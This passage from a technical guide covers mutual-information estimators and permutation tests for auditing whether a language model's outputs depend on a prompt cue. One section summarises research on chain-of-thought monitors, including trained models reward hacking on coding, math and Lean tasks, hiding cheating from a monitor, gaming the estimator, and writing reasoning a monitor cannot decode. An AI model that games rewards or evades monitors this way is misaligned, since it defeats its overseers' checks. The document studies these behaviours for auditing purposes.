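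The Miller–Madow correction breaks down when tables are sparser. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates the information between the class of an image or other data point and the region of input space in which a neural network places it. Where there were more than 0.3 regions per data point, the plug-in estimate averaged 2.6 bits and the correction averaged 3.7 bits, so the corrected values were often negative, which is impossible for information. The more elaborate corrections of Grassberger and of Chao and Shen failed less visibly. When nearly every region held a single point, they left the estimate almost at its maximum, whatever the network had learned. Estimates from repeated training runs also agreed more closely where the bias was worse, with a spread of 0.025 bits compared with 0.148 bits in well-filled tables. Close agreement between repeated audits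 therefore doesn't show that the estimate is right.

The same thing happens in an audit if the tester treats every distinct written assessment as its own category. If no two assessments are identical, each one occurs either only with the sentence or only without it, so the text appears to predict perfectly whether the sentence was present. The plug-in estimate is then 1 bit even if the sentence has no effect, so free text needs other estimators.

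Another correction estimates the bias by shuffling the cue labels among the responses to each application and recomputing the estimate. The tester repeats this many times and subtracts the average from the original estimate. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* does this with 500 shuffles per neuron. If the review sentence has no effect, the real labels are statistically equivalent to a shuffle, so the corrected estimate averages exactly zero even with ten responses per application. This requires the labels to be interchangeable within an application, which is guaranteed when the tester assigns the cue by coin flip but not when the data come from existing logs.

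Shuffling also removes most of the bias when the effect is small. With approval rates of 50% and 60% and five responses per condition, the exact average is 0.0998 bits for the plug-in estimate and 0.0913 bits for the shuffled estimates. The difference is 0.0085 bits, close to the true value of 0.0073. The corrected estimate from a single audit of 1,000 applications would still vary around 0.0085 bits by about 0.004 bits.

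The method subtracts too much when the dependence is strong. If the sentence turned every rejection into an approval, the plug-in estimate would be correct at 1 bit, but the shuffled estimates would average 0.086 bits, so the corrected figure would be 0.914 bits. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports the same pattern in neural recordings, where the method slightly underestimates the information when it is high and is less biased when it is low. Auditors mostly look for small effects, and underestimating a large one rarely changes the conclusion, so shuffling is probably the best default for yes/no decisions with few responses per prompt.

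Shrinkage takes a different approach and adjusts the frequencies before they go into the formula. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, pull each observed frequency f toward equal frequencies in all k cells:

adjusted frequency = λ/k + (1 − λ) f, with λ = (1 − Σf²) / [(n − 1) Σ(1/k − f)²], capped at 1.

The weight λ is large when there are few responses or when the observed frequencies are nearly equal. For the table of ten responses above, the formula gives a λ above 1, so the adjusted frequencies are all 0.25 and the estimated dependence is zero, which is sensible for such weak evidence. If all five responses with the sentence were approvals and all five without it were rejections, λ would be 0.22 and the estimate would fall from 1 bit to 0.50.

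*Ranking Biomarkers Through Mutual Information* (2016) simulated a two-valued cue and output with 25 strata and no true dependence. As the sample grew, the shrinkage estimate approached zero much faster than the plug-in estimate. But shrinkage can also create an apparent dependence. Suppose the review sentence is in 80% of the prompts and the model approves 90% of the time with or without it. With ten responses, λ is typically about 0.16, and the adjusted frequencies imply approval rates of 86% with the sentence and 77% without it. Using a fair coin to decide whether each prompt includes the sentence avoids this, because shrinkage then moves both rates by the same amount.

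Hausser and Strimmer compared nine estimators of entropy. With 1,000 categories, shrinkage was among the three best, while the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimators did worst in three of four scenarios. But Ince and colleagues point out that information is a small difference between large entropies, so an error that is negligible for the entropies may be large for the information. They add that a test for whether any dependence exists may work better without a correction, because corrections add variance and so reduce the test's power.

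More advanced estimators mainly help with large tables and offer little improvement on a table with two cue values and two decisions. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) show in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* that when both variables have S possible values, the number of samples needed in the worst case is on the order of S² for the plug-in estimator and S²/ln S for the best possible estimator. In a simulation with 200 values per variable, their estimator recovered a network of dependencies from about 5,000 samples, while the plug-in estimator needed more than 25,000.

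### Using the output probabilities

If the interface returns the probability of each possible answer, the tester doesn't have to estimate it from counts. For a cue that is present half the time, each response y to application x under cue value c gets the score

log₂ p(y|x,c) − log₂ {[p(y|x,0) + p(y|x,1)] / 2}

The first term uses the probability of the response under the prompt that produced it. The second uses the average of the response's probabilities with and without the cue, which is the probability someone would assign to it without knowing whether the cue was there. The score is positive when the response was more likely under the actual prompt than under the alternative. The average score is the mutual information for that application. The scores for approval rates of 60% and 50% are as follows.

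| Prompt | Decision | Probability | Average over both prompts | Score in bits | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | Approve | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.126 | 30% |
| With the sentence | Reject | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.170 | 20% |
| Without the sentence | Approve | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.138 | 25% |
| Without the sentence | Reject | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.152 | 25% |

The average score, weighted by the last column, is 0.0073 bits. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions, which is the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average distribution. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no outputs in common.

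For a yes/no decision, the tester can fill in the whole table with two queries, one with the sentence and one without. An audit of 1,000 applications then takes 2,000 queries instead of 10,000, and the result for each application is exact. The only remaining uncertainty is whether those applications are representative.

With longer outputs there are too many possible responses to list, so the tester has to sample some and average their scores. Individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation in this example of about 0.145 bits, twenty times the average. With 10,000 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.0015 bits, and the average has no upward bias because the tester never estimates a probability from counts.

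### Estimating the information between reasoning and answers

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues apply this kind of estimate to a model's written reasoning, R, and its output, Y. In their study, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning to detect cheating.

A cue has two values, but there is no end to the reasoning a model might write, so the average in the second term has to come from a sample. For each prompt, Anwar and colleagues generate 16 pairs of reasoning and output. The score of output yᵢ, which followed reasoning rᵢ, is

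log p(yᵢ|x,rᵢ) − log [(1/16) Σₖ p(yᵢ|x,rₖ)]

The second term pairs the output with each of the 16 pieces of reasoning in turn and averages its probability.

This estimate is too low on average, whereas the plug-in estimate is too high. The 16 pieces of reasoning include the output's own, and the output is usually more probable under that piece than under the others. Including it raises the average in the second term and so lowers the score. The average is also at least one-sixteenth of p(yᵢ|x,rᵢ), so no score can exceed log 16, or 4 bits, even if the true information is much greater.

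Anwar and colleagues then prove that information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to benefit from the reasoning. Let A be the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and suppose that A depends only on the prompt and the output. Let δ be the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt.

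1. The gain is limited by what the reasoning reveals about A, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(A;R|X)), in nats. The accuracy can rise by no more than the total change in the monitor's probabilities for A, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that change by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
2. The information about the output splits into two parts that can't be negative: I(Y;R|X) = I(A;R|X) + I(Y;R|A,X). If the monitor gains anything, the first part is positive, and so is the total. But the total can also be positive when the first part is zero.

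The second case would occur if the reasoning determined a program's variable names but did not affect whether the program cheats. Because of the square root in the bound, even a small number of bits can matter. If the reasoning contains just 0.0073 bits of information about A, the bound still allows a gain of ten percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that allow cheating. In the coding task, the model could see two of the three tests and write a program that passed only those. In the math task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, including an empty one such as "True". They compared training with a reward for the task alone, with an added reward for reasoning that the monitor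 judged honest, and with a further reward for a high information estimate.

| Task | Reward | Cheating | Monitor accuracy | Information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 95.7% | 92.5% | 0.002 |
| Coding | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 0.004 |
| Coding | Task + monitor + information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 0.030 |
| Math | Task | 99.1% | 31.9% | −0.116 |
| Math | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | −0.160 |
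| Math | Task + monitor + information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 0.069 |
| Lean | Task | 85.1% | 16.0% | 0.019 |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.023 |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 0.059 |

Rewarding information reduced cheating sharply on all three tasks. But it also lowered accuracy on the math task, from 23.6% when the reward was for correct answers only to 19.0%.

The table also shows that the information estimate only loosely tracks the monitor's accuracy. In the Lean task, adding the monitor's reward slightly raised the estimate, while accuracy fell from 16.0% to 0.8%. In the coding task with the task reward alone, the monitor was right 92.5% of the time, although the estimate was almost zero. The model cheated so often that a monitor could have done at least as well by answering "cheating" every time, without reading any reasoning.

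The estimates are in nats divided by output length, so they aren't comparable with the bits in the grant example. The negative values for the math task can't be amounts of information. The original score can't have a negative average if it uses the same probabilities that the model used to generate the outputs. The negative values may therefore come from dividing by length, which gives short outputs more weight, or the score may have used different probabilities. Either way, the figures are better suited to comparing training runs than to measuring how strong the dependence is.

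A model could also raise the estimate without becoming easier to monitor, for example by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the estimator works and how to exploit it. The share of its reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26.0%, but the estimate rose only from 0.051 to 0.058. Copying brings little benefit if the model would have given the same answer after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning. A more worrying case came from a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, and that run had by far the highest estimate, although the model solved few of the equations.

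### When the interface hides probabilities or reasoning

Anwar and colleagues ran open models themselves, so they could compute the probability of any output after any reasoning. A tester whose interface returns no probabilities has to count answers instead, which biases the estimate.

Some interfaces might return probabilities only for the words the model has just written. The tester then knows how likely a written assessment was with the review sentence, but not how likely the same text would have been without it, and computing the score requires both. A one-word decision avoids this problem if the interface also lists the most likely alternatives. The tester should add up the probabilities of variants such as "Approve" and "approve", and check that the probabilities reflect the sampling temperature in use, since temperature changes the distribution.

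Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over everything it might have written first:

p(y|x,c) = Σᵣ p(r|x,c) p(y|x,c,r)

The interface returns at most the last factor, and only for the one piece of reasoning the model produced. That probability is usually close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the decision. Suppose the model approves an application half the time regardless of the review sentence, but always gives its decision a probability of 99% after reasoning. If the tester runs each application once with the sentence and once without, the two decisions will differ half the time. In those cases the probabilities of approval are 99% and 1%, and the calculated dependence is 0.92 bits. The average over many applications is 0.46 bits, although the true dependence is zero.

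The tester can approximate the sum by running the model several times under each condition and averaging the probabilities. The more the reasoning settles the decision, the less this improves on counting. If the reasoning settles it completely, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and averaging them is the same as counting, so five runs per condition again give a bias of about 0.09 bits. If the reasoning only moves the probability of approval to 25% or 75%, the averages vary less between sets of runs, and the bias falls to about 0.019 bits. That is still more than twice the true dependence in the grant example, so the tester needs more runs or a correction such as shuffling.

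## Estimating dependence in free text

The grant-grading model might also write a 200-word assessment of each application. Counting doesn't work for these, because two assessments are almost never identical and each would form its own category. The tester needs a method that treats similar texts as partly the same.

One method converts each response into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and estimates the dependence from the distances between embeddings. The other trains a classifier to predict from the response whether the prompt contained the cue. If its predictions beat chance on responses not used in training, the responses depend on the cue.

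### Estimating from distances

*Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, developed the standard nearest-neighbour estimator. It applies when both variables are continuous, so we assume for now that the cue C is a number, such as the amount an applicant requests, and that Y is the embedded assessment. For N responses, the estimator works as follows.

1. For each pair of responses, measure the distance between the cues and the distance between the texts, and keep the larger of the two.
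2. For each response, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour by this measure.
3. Count the responses whose cue is closer than ε (n_C) and those whose text is closer than ε (n_Y).
4. Average over all responses:

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_C + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)] nats

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The formula compares the number of neighbours that are close in both cue and text with the number expected by chance. Suppose that N is 1,000, k is 3, and one response has n_C = 29 and n_Y = 49. If cue and text were independent, about 30 × 50/1,000 = 1.5 responses would be close in both. There are three, so this response contributes 0.54 nats.

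The digamma function ψ comes from an exact result. For N random points from any distribution, the logarithm of the probability mass closer to a point than its k-th neighbour is ψ(k) − ψ(N) on average. This gives an estimate of entropy, and mutual information is H(C) + H(Y) − H(C,Y). But estimating the three entropies separately would use three different distances, and the errors wouldn't cancel. Kraskov and colleagues therefore use the same distance ε for all three.

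In their simulations, the estimate averaged zero for independent variables with every distribution they tried. They conjecture that this always holds but have no proof. That would be valuable in an audit, where the true dependence is often close to zero and the plug-in estimate is much too high.

The review sentence is either present or absent, so it has no useful distances. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, adapted the method to one discrete and one continuous variable. For each response, the tester finds the k-th nearest response with the same cue value, then counts the m responses of either kind that are at least as close. With N_c responses sharing that cue value, the score is

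ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(N_c) − ψ(m) nats.

Suppose there are 1,000 assessments, half of them written with the review sentence, and k is 5. To reach the five nearest assessments with the same label, the tester passes three with the other label, so m is 8. If the sentence had no effect, m would average 10. The score is 0.18 nats, or 0.27 bits.

When a coin flip decides the labels and the sentence has no effect, the labels around any response are in random order, and the average score is exactly zero. This holds for an embedding of any dimension, even with only ten responses to a single application. A tester with several responses per application can therefore compute the estimate separately for each application and average the results, which conditions on the application without embedding it.

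The choice of k depends on the purpose. A small k keeps the neighbourhoods small and the bias low, while a large k is better for testing whether any dependence exists, according to *Unified functional network and nonlinear time series analysis for complex systems science* (2015), which describes a software package for such estimates.

### When every application is different

With only one response per application, the tester has to compare responses to similar applications. Frenzel and Pompe extended the nearest-neighbour method to this case by adding a third distance, between the applications X. The distance ε now runs to the k-th neighbour in all three respects, and the estimate is

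Î = ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_CX + 1) + ψ(n_YX + 1) − ψ(n_X + 1)] nats.

n_X counts the responses whose applications are closer than ε, n_CX counts those that are also close in cue, and n_YX counts those that are also close in text. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) describes the procedure for sensor data and excludes neighbours recorded within a short time of each other, which may be similar only because conditions had not yet changed. This precaution also makes sense for logs.

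Real data often mix categories with continuous quantities, and some values repeat exactly. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) adapts the estimator to such data. The adapted version sets the distance between two different categories to 1 and counts all points that tie for k-th nearest. One of the paper's simulations modeled an insect that lays eggs at a random rate. The number of surviving young depends on the rate only through the number of eggs, so the conditional mutual information between the rate and the number of survivors, given the number of eggs, is zero. In this and three other simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations, the adapted estimator was more accurate than earlier ones.

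Those simulations conditioned on a single number, whereas the embedding of an application contains hundreds. Mesner and Shalizi also proved that, for a fixed sample size, their estimate converges to zero as the conditioning variable gains dimensions, provided the new dimensions keep adding information, no matter how strong the true dependence is.

This happens because the estimator uses only the largest distance. Suppose the most similar pair of applications differs by more than 1 on some coordinate of the embedding. The presence or absence of the review sentence is a difference of only 1, so it doesn't affect which responses count as neighbours. If the texts are also closer together than the applications, then n_X, n_CX and n_YX all equal k. In Mesner and Shalizi's version, which doesn't add 1 to the counts, the score is ψ(k) − ψ(k) − ψ(k) + ψ(k) = 0. An estimate near zero from logs of unique,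 embedded prompts is therefore very weak evidence that the model ignores the cue.

Witter and Houghton (2024), in *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid comparing distances of different kinds. Around each data point they draw three separate regions, containing the h nearest points in cue, in text and in application. They then count the overlaps, and the estimate is

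Î = average of log [h × h_CYX / (h_CX × h_YX)].

In their illustration, the region for the conditioning variable holds 22 points. Of these, 6 are close in the first variable, 9 in the second, and 4 in both. The score is log₂(22 × 4/(6 × 9)), or 0.70 bits. Some of this is due to chance. If the two variables were unrelated, the overlap would vary like the number of marked balls in a random draw from an urn, and the average score for these counts would be 0.15 bits. Subtracting this average leaves 0.55 bits.

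The method needs only the distances between points, not their coordinates, so a tester could use the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. In simulations with one- and two-dimensional variables, it came closer than two versions of the Kraskov method to the true value, which was estimated from a histogram with 5 million points. All three needed about 3,500 points to reach their best accuracy in one dimension, and they converged more slowly in two.

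Witter and Houghton choose h by trying different values and keeping the one with the highest corrected estimate. They note that this biases the result upward when the information is low, because it selects favorable noise. A tester auditing for a small dependence should therefore fix h in advance or repeat the whole search on shuffled labels.

### Training a classifier to guess the cue

If a fair coin decides whether each prompt includes the review sentence, then the uncertainty about the cue is exactly 1 bit before anyone reads the response. The conditional mutual information is the part of this bit that the response removes:

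I(C;Y|X) = 1 − H(C|X,Y)

A classifier that reads the application and the response, and gives a probability q to each value of the cue, provides an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q for the value that was actually in the prompt. This equals H(C|X,Y) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. The divergence can't be negative, so

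I(C;Y|X) ≥ 1 − cross-entropy.

A cross-entropy of 0.95 bits therefore implies at least 0.05 bits of dependence, up to sampling error. A classifier that always reports 63% confidence and is right 63% of the time has this cross-entropy. Its loss on a single response has a standard deviation of about 0.37 bits. With 1,000 independent test responses, the standard error is 0.012 bits, so the 95% interval for the bound is about 0.03 to 0.07 bits.

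The test responses must be separate from the training responses. A large classifier can memorize its training data and reach a cross-entropy near zero, which would suggest a full bit of dependence. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) gives the same warning for classifiers that use brain activity to guess what a person is looking at. In an audit, it is also safest to keep all responses to one application on the same side of the split. If exactly five of ten responses had the review sentence, and the classifier saw all five in training, it could infer that the other five didn't.

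A response might also reveal the cue by mentioning the review. This dependence is real but not hidden. The tester can delete every passage that mentions a review, using the same rule for all responses, and the bound still holds because processing the text can't add information. Discarding whole responses that mention a review would be a mistake, because the cue influences which ones do.

A weak classifier makes the bound too low, which matters most for small effects. In the original example, where approvals rise from 50% to 60%, the best possible guesser is right 55% of the time. If the classifier reports 55% confidence, its cross-entropy is 0.993 bits and the bound is 0.007 bits, which is nearly all of the true dependence. If it is overconfident by five points, reporting 60% confidence while still being right 55% of the time, its cross-entropy is 1.0002 bits and the bound falls just below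 zero, which hides the entire effect.

The tester can avoid this problem by ignoring the reported confidence and tabulating the guesses against the true cues. The mutual information in this table can't exceed the dependence of the responses on the cue. If the guesses are right 55% of the time in both conditions, the mutual information is again 0.007 bits. All the guesses go into one table instead of one per application, so with 1,000 test responses the plug-in bias is only about 0.0007 bits.

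But Zheng and Benjamini caution that bounds based on error rates can be far too low. Suppose the review sentence completely determines the assessment for a tenth of applications and has no effect on the rest. An ideal classifier is certain about that tenth and guesses at random on the rest, so it is right 55% of the time. The table of guesses gives an estimate of only 0.007 bits. The cross-entropy is 0.9 bits, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 bits. It makes sense to compute both estimates, and to adjust the classifier's confidence on a third set of responses before measuring its cross-entropy.

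### Neural estimators and their ceiling

Machine-learning researchers have developed more general estimators for cases where both variables are complex, such as an image and its caption. MINE (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network T to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. It uses the inequality

I(C;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

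InfoNCE has the network pick the true partner out of K candidates. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of e^T for the true pair to the average of e^T over all K candidates, so it can't exceed ln K. For the same reason, the estimate Anwar and colleagues computed from 16 pieces of reasoning can't exceed ln 16.

When a coin flip decides the cue, these methods learn nothing beyond what the classifier learns, because the ideal T is the logarithm of twice the probability of the cue given the response. The classifier estimates that probability directly.

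Some conditional versions also rely on a classifier. *Conditional Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) describes a network that learns to distinguish real triples of cue, text and application from triples in which a fresh draw replaces the cue. The ratio of its two output probabilities estimates the ratio of densities inside the logarithm of I(C;Y|X). Drawing a realistic replacement cue for a given application is hard with logged data, but in a randomized test the tester can just flip the coin again. *CCMI* (2019), which also builds conditional estimators from classifiers, leaves calculating p-values to future work, but the tester can calculate them by re-flipping the coin.

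*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves the best-known limit on these methods. It applies to any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. When N is at least 50, the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, however large the true mutual information is.

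McAllester and Stratos explain why with an argument about a closely related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q. If Q is very far from P and we replace a fraction 1/N of Q with P, the divergence between P and the resulting mixture is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from the replaced part, in which case the sample looks exactly like one from Q. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore can't give an estimate much above ln N for Q either. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

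This ceiling hardly matters for testing a single cue. With 1,000 responses it is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits, while a two-valued cue carries at most 1 bit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the limit in terms of sample size. A high-confidence bound of I nats requires about e^I samples, so a bound of 1 bit (0.69 nats) requires about two.

McAllester and Stratos avoid the ceiling by estimating mutual information as a difference of two entropies, using cross-entropy for each. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. In a randomized audit, the first entropy is that of the coin, which is exactly 1 bit. Only the second needs estimating, so 1 − cross-entropy is a lower bound.

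### What the 2026 benchmark covers

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested seven estimators on data with known mutual information. Some of the data came from simple distributions, which they made harder by applying a reversible transformation to each variable separately, leaving the mutual information unchanged. The rest were pairs of real images that shared only a known property, such as the digit shown or the brightness.

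No method was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour estimators did best in low dimensions but became too slow for raw images. MINE and InfoNCE worked with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but couldn't measure high values. MINDE, which uses diffusion models, handled high values better but needed more data.

When the true mutual information was high, every estimator underestimated it, even on the simplest distributions. Foresti and colleagues attribute this partly to limited numerical precision. For two normally distributed variables, a correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to only 6.56 nats, close to where the estimates leveled off. Higher values require correlations even closer to 1, where single-precision numbers can barely represent the differences.

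The results near zero are more relevant to an audit. On 16-number embeddings of small photographs, the Kraskov estimator and MINE had errors of 0.02 nats or less at every level tested. MINDE's better version had an error of 0.07 nats (about 0.1 bits) when the true information was zero, which is more than ten times the dependence in the original grant example. Another nearest-neighbour method, WKL, had an error equal to the true value at every level, as it would if it always returned zero.

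But even the good results don't show that these estimators can detect a subtle cue. The smallest nonzero dependence in the photograph tests was 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), about a hundred times the 0.0073 bits in the grant example. An error of 0.01 nats would be negligible in the photograph tests, but it is about twice the size of the effect in the grant example.

Foresti and colleagues also recommend compressing complex data before estimating, even for neural methods. MINE failed on the raw photographs but was nearly perfect on their embeddings. The researchers had trained a network for the purpose, and its embeddings evidently preserved the property the paired images shared. A general-purpose text embedding may not preserve the effect of a review sentence.

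### Comparing responses by similarity

Of the methods designed for language models, distribution-based perturbation analysis is the most similar to the embedding approach. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* to test whether changing a prompt changes the distribution of the model's responses.

1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and embed them all.
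2. Compute the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, for every pair of original responses. Do the same for every pair of one original and one changed response.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, which is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the 2k responses between the two groups many times, recompute the effect size each time, and calculate the p-value as in the conditional randomization test.

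The shuffling applies to the responses and not to the similarities, because similarities that involve the same response are correlated.

In the main case study, nine models answered a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly. Of the four non-medical roles (comedian, robot from the future, child and reviewer for an AI conference), two had a significant effect on GPT-4 and three on GPT-3.5. Of the seven smaller models, only Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. For Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues interpret as a lack of robustness.

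In another study, models gave advice on heart disease, and the test had to distinguish changes that should affect the advice, such as a different cholesterol level, from changes that shouldn't, such as a different patient name. Phi-3 did best at an accepted false-alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. A third study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' responses with GPT-4's. With the number of samples used, only the responses from SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly.

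The effect size compares similarities between responses, not the responses themselves, so it does not estimate I(C;Y|X), even though both can take the form of a Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also has its own upward bias. Comparisons that showed no significant change in the main study still scored between 0.12 and 0.28.

The test can also miss large changes in behavior. Suppose the model approves half of the time, any two approvals are as similar as any two rejections, and an approval and a rejection are less similar. Two original responses agree half of the time. If the review sentence raises the approval rate to 60%, or even to 100%, an original and a changed response still agree exactly half of the time. The two sets of similarities have the same distribution, so the test will usually miss the change however many responses the tester collects. Also comparing the changed responses with each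 other would reveal it, because two of them agree 52% of the time at 60% approval and always agree at 100%.

The verdicts also depend on the embedding and the distance measure. In one comparison, three of the eight roles, none of them medical, had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, while all eight did with each of three other embedding models. The four medical roles had no significant effect under Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all of them did under each of three versions of energy distance. The non-medical roles generally had larger effects whatever the choice, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the verdict on any one role. "Act as a doctor" probably does change the answers slightly, and some versions of the test are too insensitive to detect it.

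Prompt length may also matter. When Rauba and colleagues varied it from 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900. Many real grant applications are longer than 900 tokens.

### Which estimator suits which output

If the text contains a decision or a mark, the tester should first extract it and analyze it by counting, because counts are easier to interpret and need no embedding. The tester can then apply one of the methods below to the rest of the text.

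| Output and design | Suitable estimator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few numbers per response, such as length and a tone score | Ross's nearest-neighbour estimator | Misses anything the numbers leave out |
| Free text, several responses per application | Ross's estimator within each application, or a classifier | Depends on the embedding; classifier needs training data |
| Free text, one response per application, cue assigned at random | Classifier that reads the application and the response | Overconfidence can hide a small effect |
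| Free text from logs of unique prompts | Frenzel and Pompe's method, or the versions by Mesner and Shalizi and by Witter and Houghton | Can return almost zero despite a real dependence |

A classifier is probably the best choice for most randomized audits of free text. Its result is a lower bound on the dependence, and it can learn which features of the text matter, whereas a nearest-neighbour estimator gives equal weight to every difference the embedding records.

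An embedding can discard the dependence entirely. "The panel should fund this project" and "The panel should not fund this project" differ by one word and share a subject, so an embedding that mainly reflects the subject will place them close together. If the review sentence changes only the recommendation, the two groups of embeddings may be almost identical, and even a large number of responses may not reveal the effect. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result means only that the test found no shift in its similarity scores. A classifier that uses embeddings instead of the text has the same limit.

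A tester can check for this by planting an effect of known size. They take responses written without the review sentence, randomly label half of them as if the sentence had been there, and reverse the recommendation in a tenth of that half. If the estimator can't detect this change, a null result for the real sentence is little evidence against an effect of that kind.

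## Deciding whether a dependence is real, and how many queries that takes

In an audit of 1,000 applications with ten responses each, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.100 bits if the review sentence raises approvals from 50% to 60%, and about 0.091 bits even if approvals stay at 50%. An estimate above zero therefore doesn't prove by itself that approvals depend on the sentence. The tester also needs to know what estimates the same audit would produce if the sentence had no effect.

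### The permutation test

Shuffling the cue labels produces such estimates without any new queries.

1. Compute the estimate for each application and average over all applications. Call the result T.
2. Within each application, shuffle the labels "with the sentence" and "without the sentence" among its ten responses. The responses stay as they are, and each application keeps five labels of each kind.
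3. Recompute the average using the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If T is 0.100 bits and 18 of the 999 shuffled values are at least that large, the p-value is 19/1,000, or 0.019. This is nearly the same as the conditional randomization test, except that shuffling keeps the number of labels of each kind fixed, while flipping the coins again lets it vary.

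The test is valid even though the estimator is biased. If the sentence has no effect, all ten responses to an application come from the same distribution, so the real labels are one more random arrangement. The bias raises T and the shuffled values alike, so it doesn't affect how T ranks among them. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* that the false-alarm rate therefore stays within the chosen level at any sample size. A poor estimator can still make the test less likely to detect a real effect.

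Without the 1 added in the last step, the test rejects too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 shuffles and a nominal level of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate would be 9.5%.

A common shortcut is to skip the shuffling and compare G², which is 2N times the estimate in nats, with a chi-squared distribution. With few responses per application, this can produce many false positives. In the audit above, G² averages about 1,262 when the sentence has no effect, but a chi-squared variable with 1,000 degrees of freedom exceeds 1,075 only 5% of the time. The shortcut would therefore report a dependence in more than 99% of such audits.

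A test can also miss a real dependence. Kim and colleagues prove that the chi-squared and G² tests can lose all their power if the number of strata grows faster than the number of observations. Empty strata raise the threshold for an alarm but contribute no evidence. A nearly deterministic model has a similar effect, because an application that always gets the same decision adds nothing to G². In both cases, shuffling adjusts the threshold to the actual data.

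The tester must not shuffle labels between applications. If strong applications get the sentence more often, shuffling across all applications removes that imbalance from the shuffled data but not from the real data, so it looks like an effect of the sentence. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) shows the same problem in a simulation with continuous variables, where unrestricted shuffling increases false positives.

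When every application occurs only once, as in most logs, Runge's method shuffles labels among each case's five to ten nearest neighbours. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective*, show that groups of two can be enough. If similar applications have similar chances of review and approval, shuffling within pairs loses at most a constant factor of power compared with the best possible test. The tester can use the applications to form the pairs, but not the cues or outputs. Shah and Peters's theorem implies that some such similarity assumption is unavoidable when every prompt is unique.

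### Why ten responses are not ten prompts

Suppose a tester adds the review sentence to 100 applications, leaves it out of another 100, and runs every prompt ten times. That gives 2,000 responses, but responses to the same application tend to agree. If one group happens to contain more strong applications, rerunning the prompts doesn't correct the imbalance.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this agreement for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The median correlation ρ between runs on the same problem was 0.74. With R runs per problem, the variance of the average score is

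1 + (R − 1)ρ

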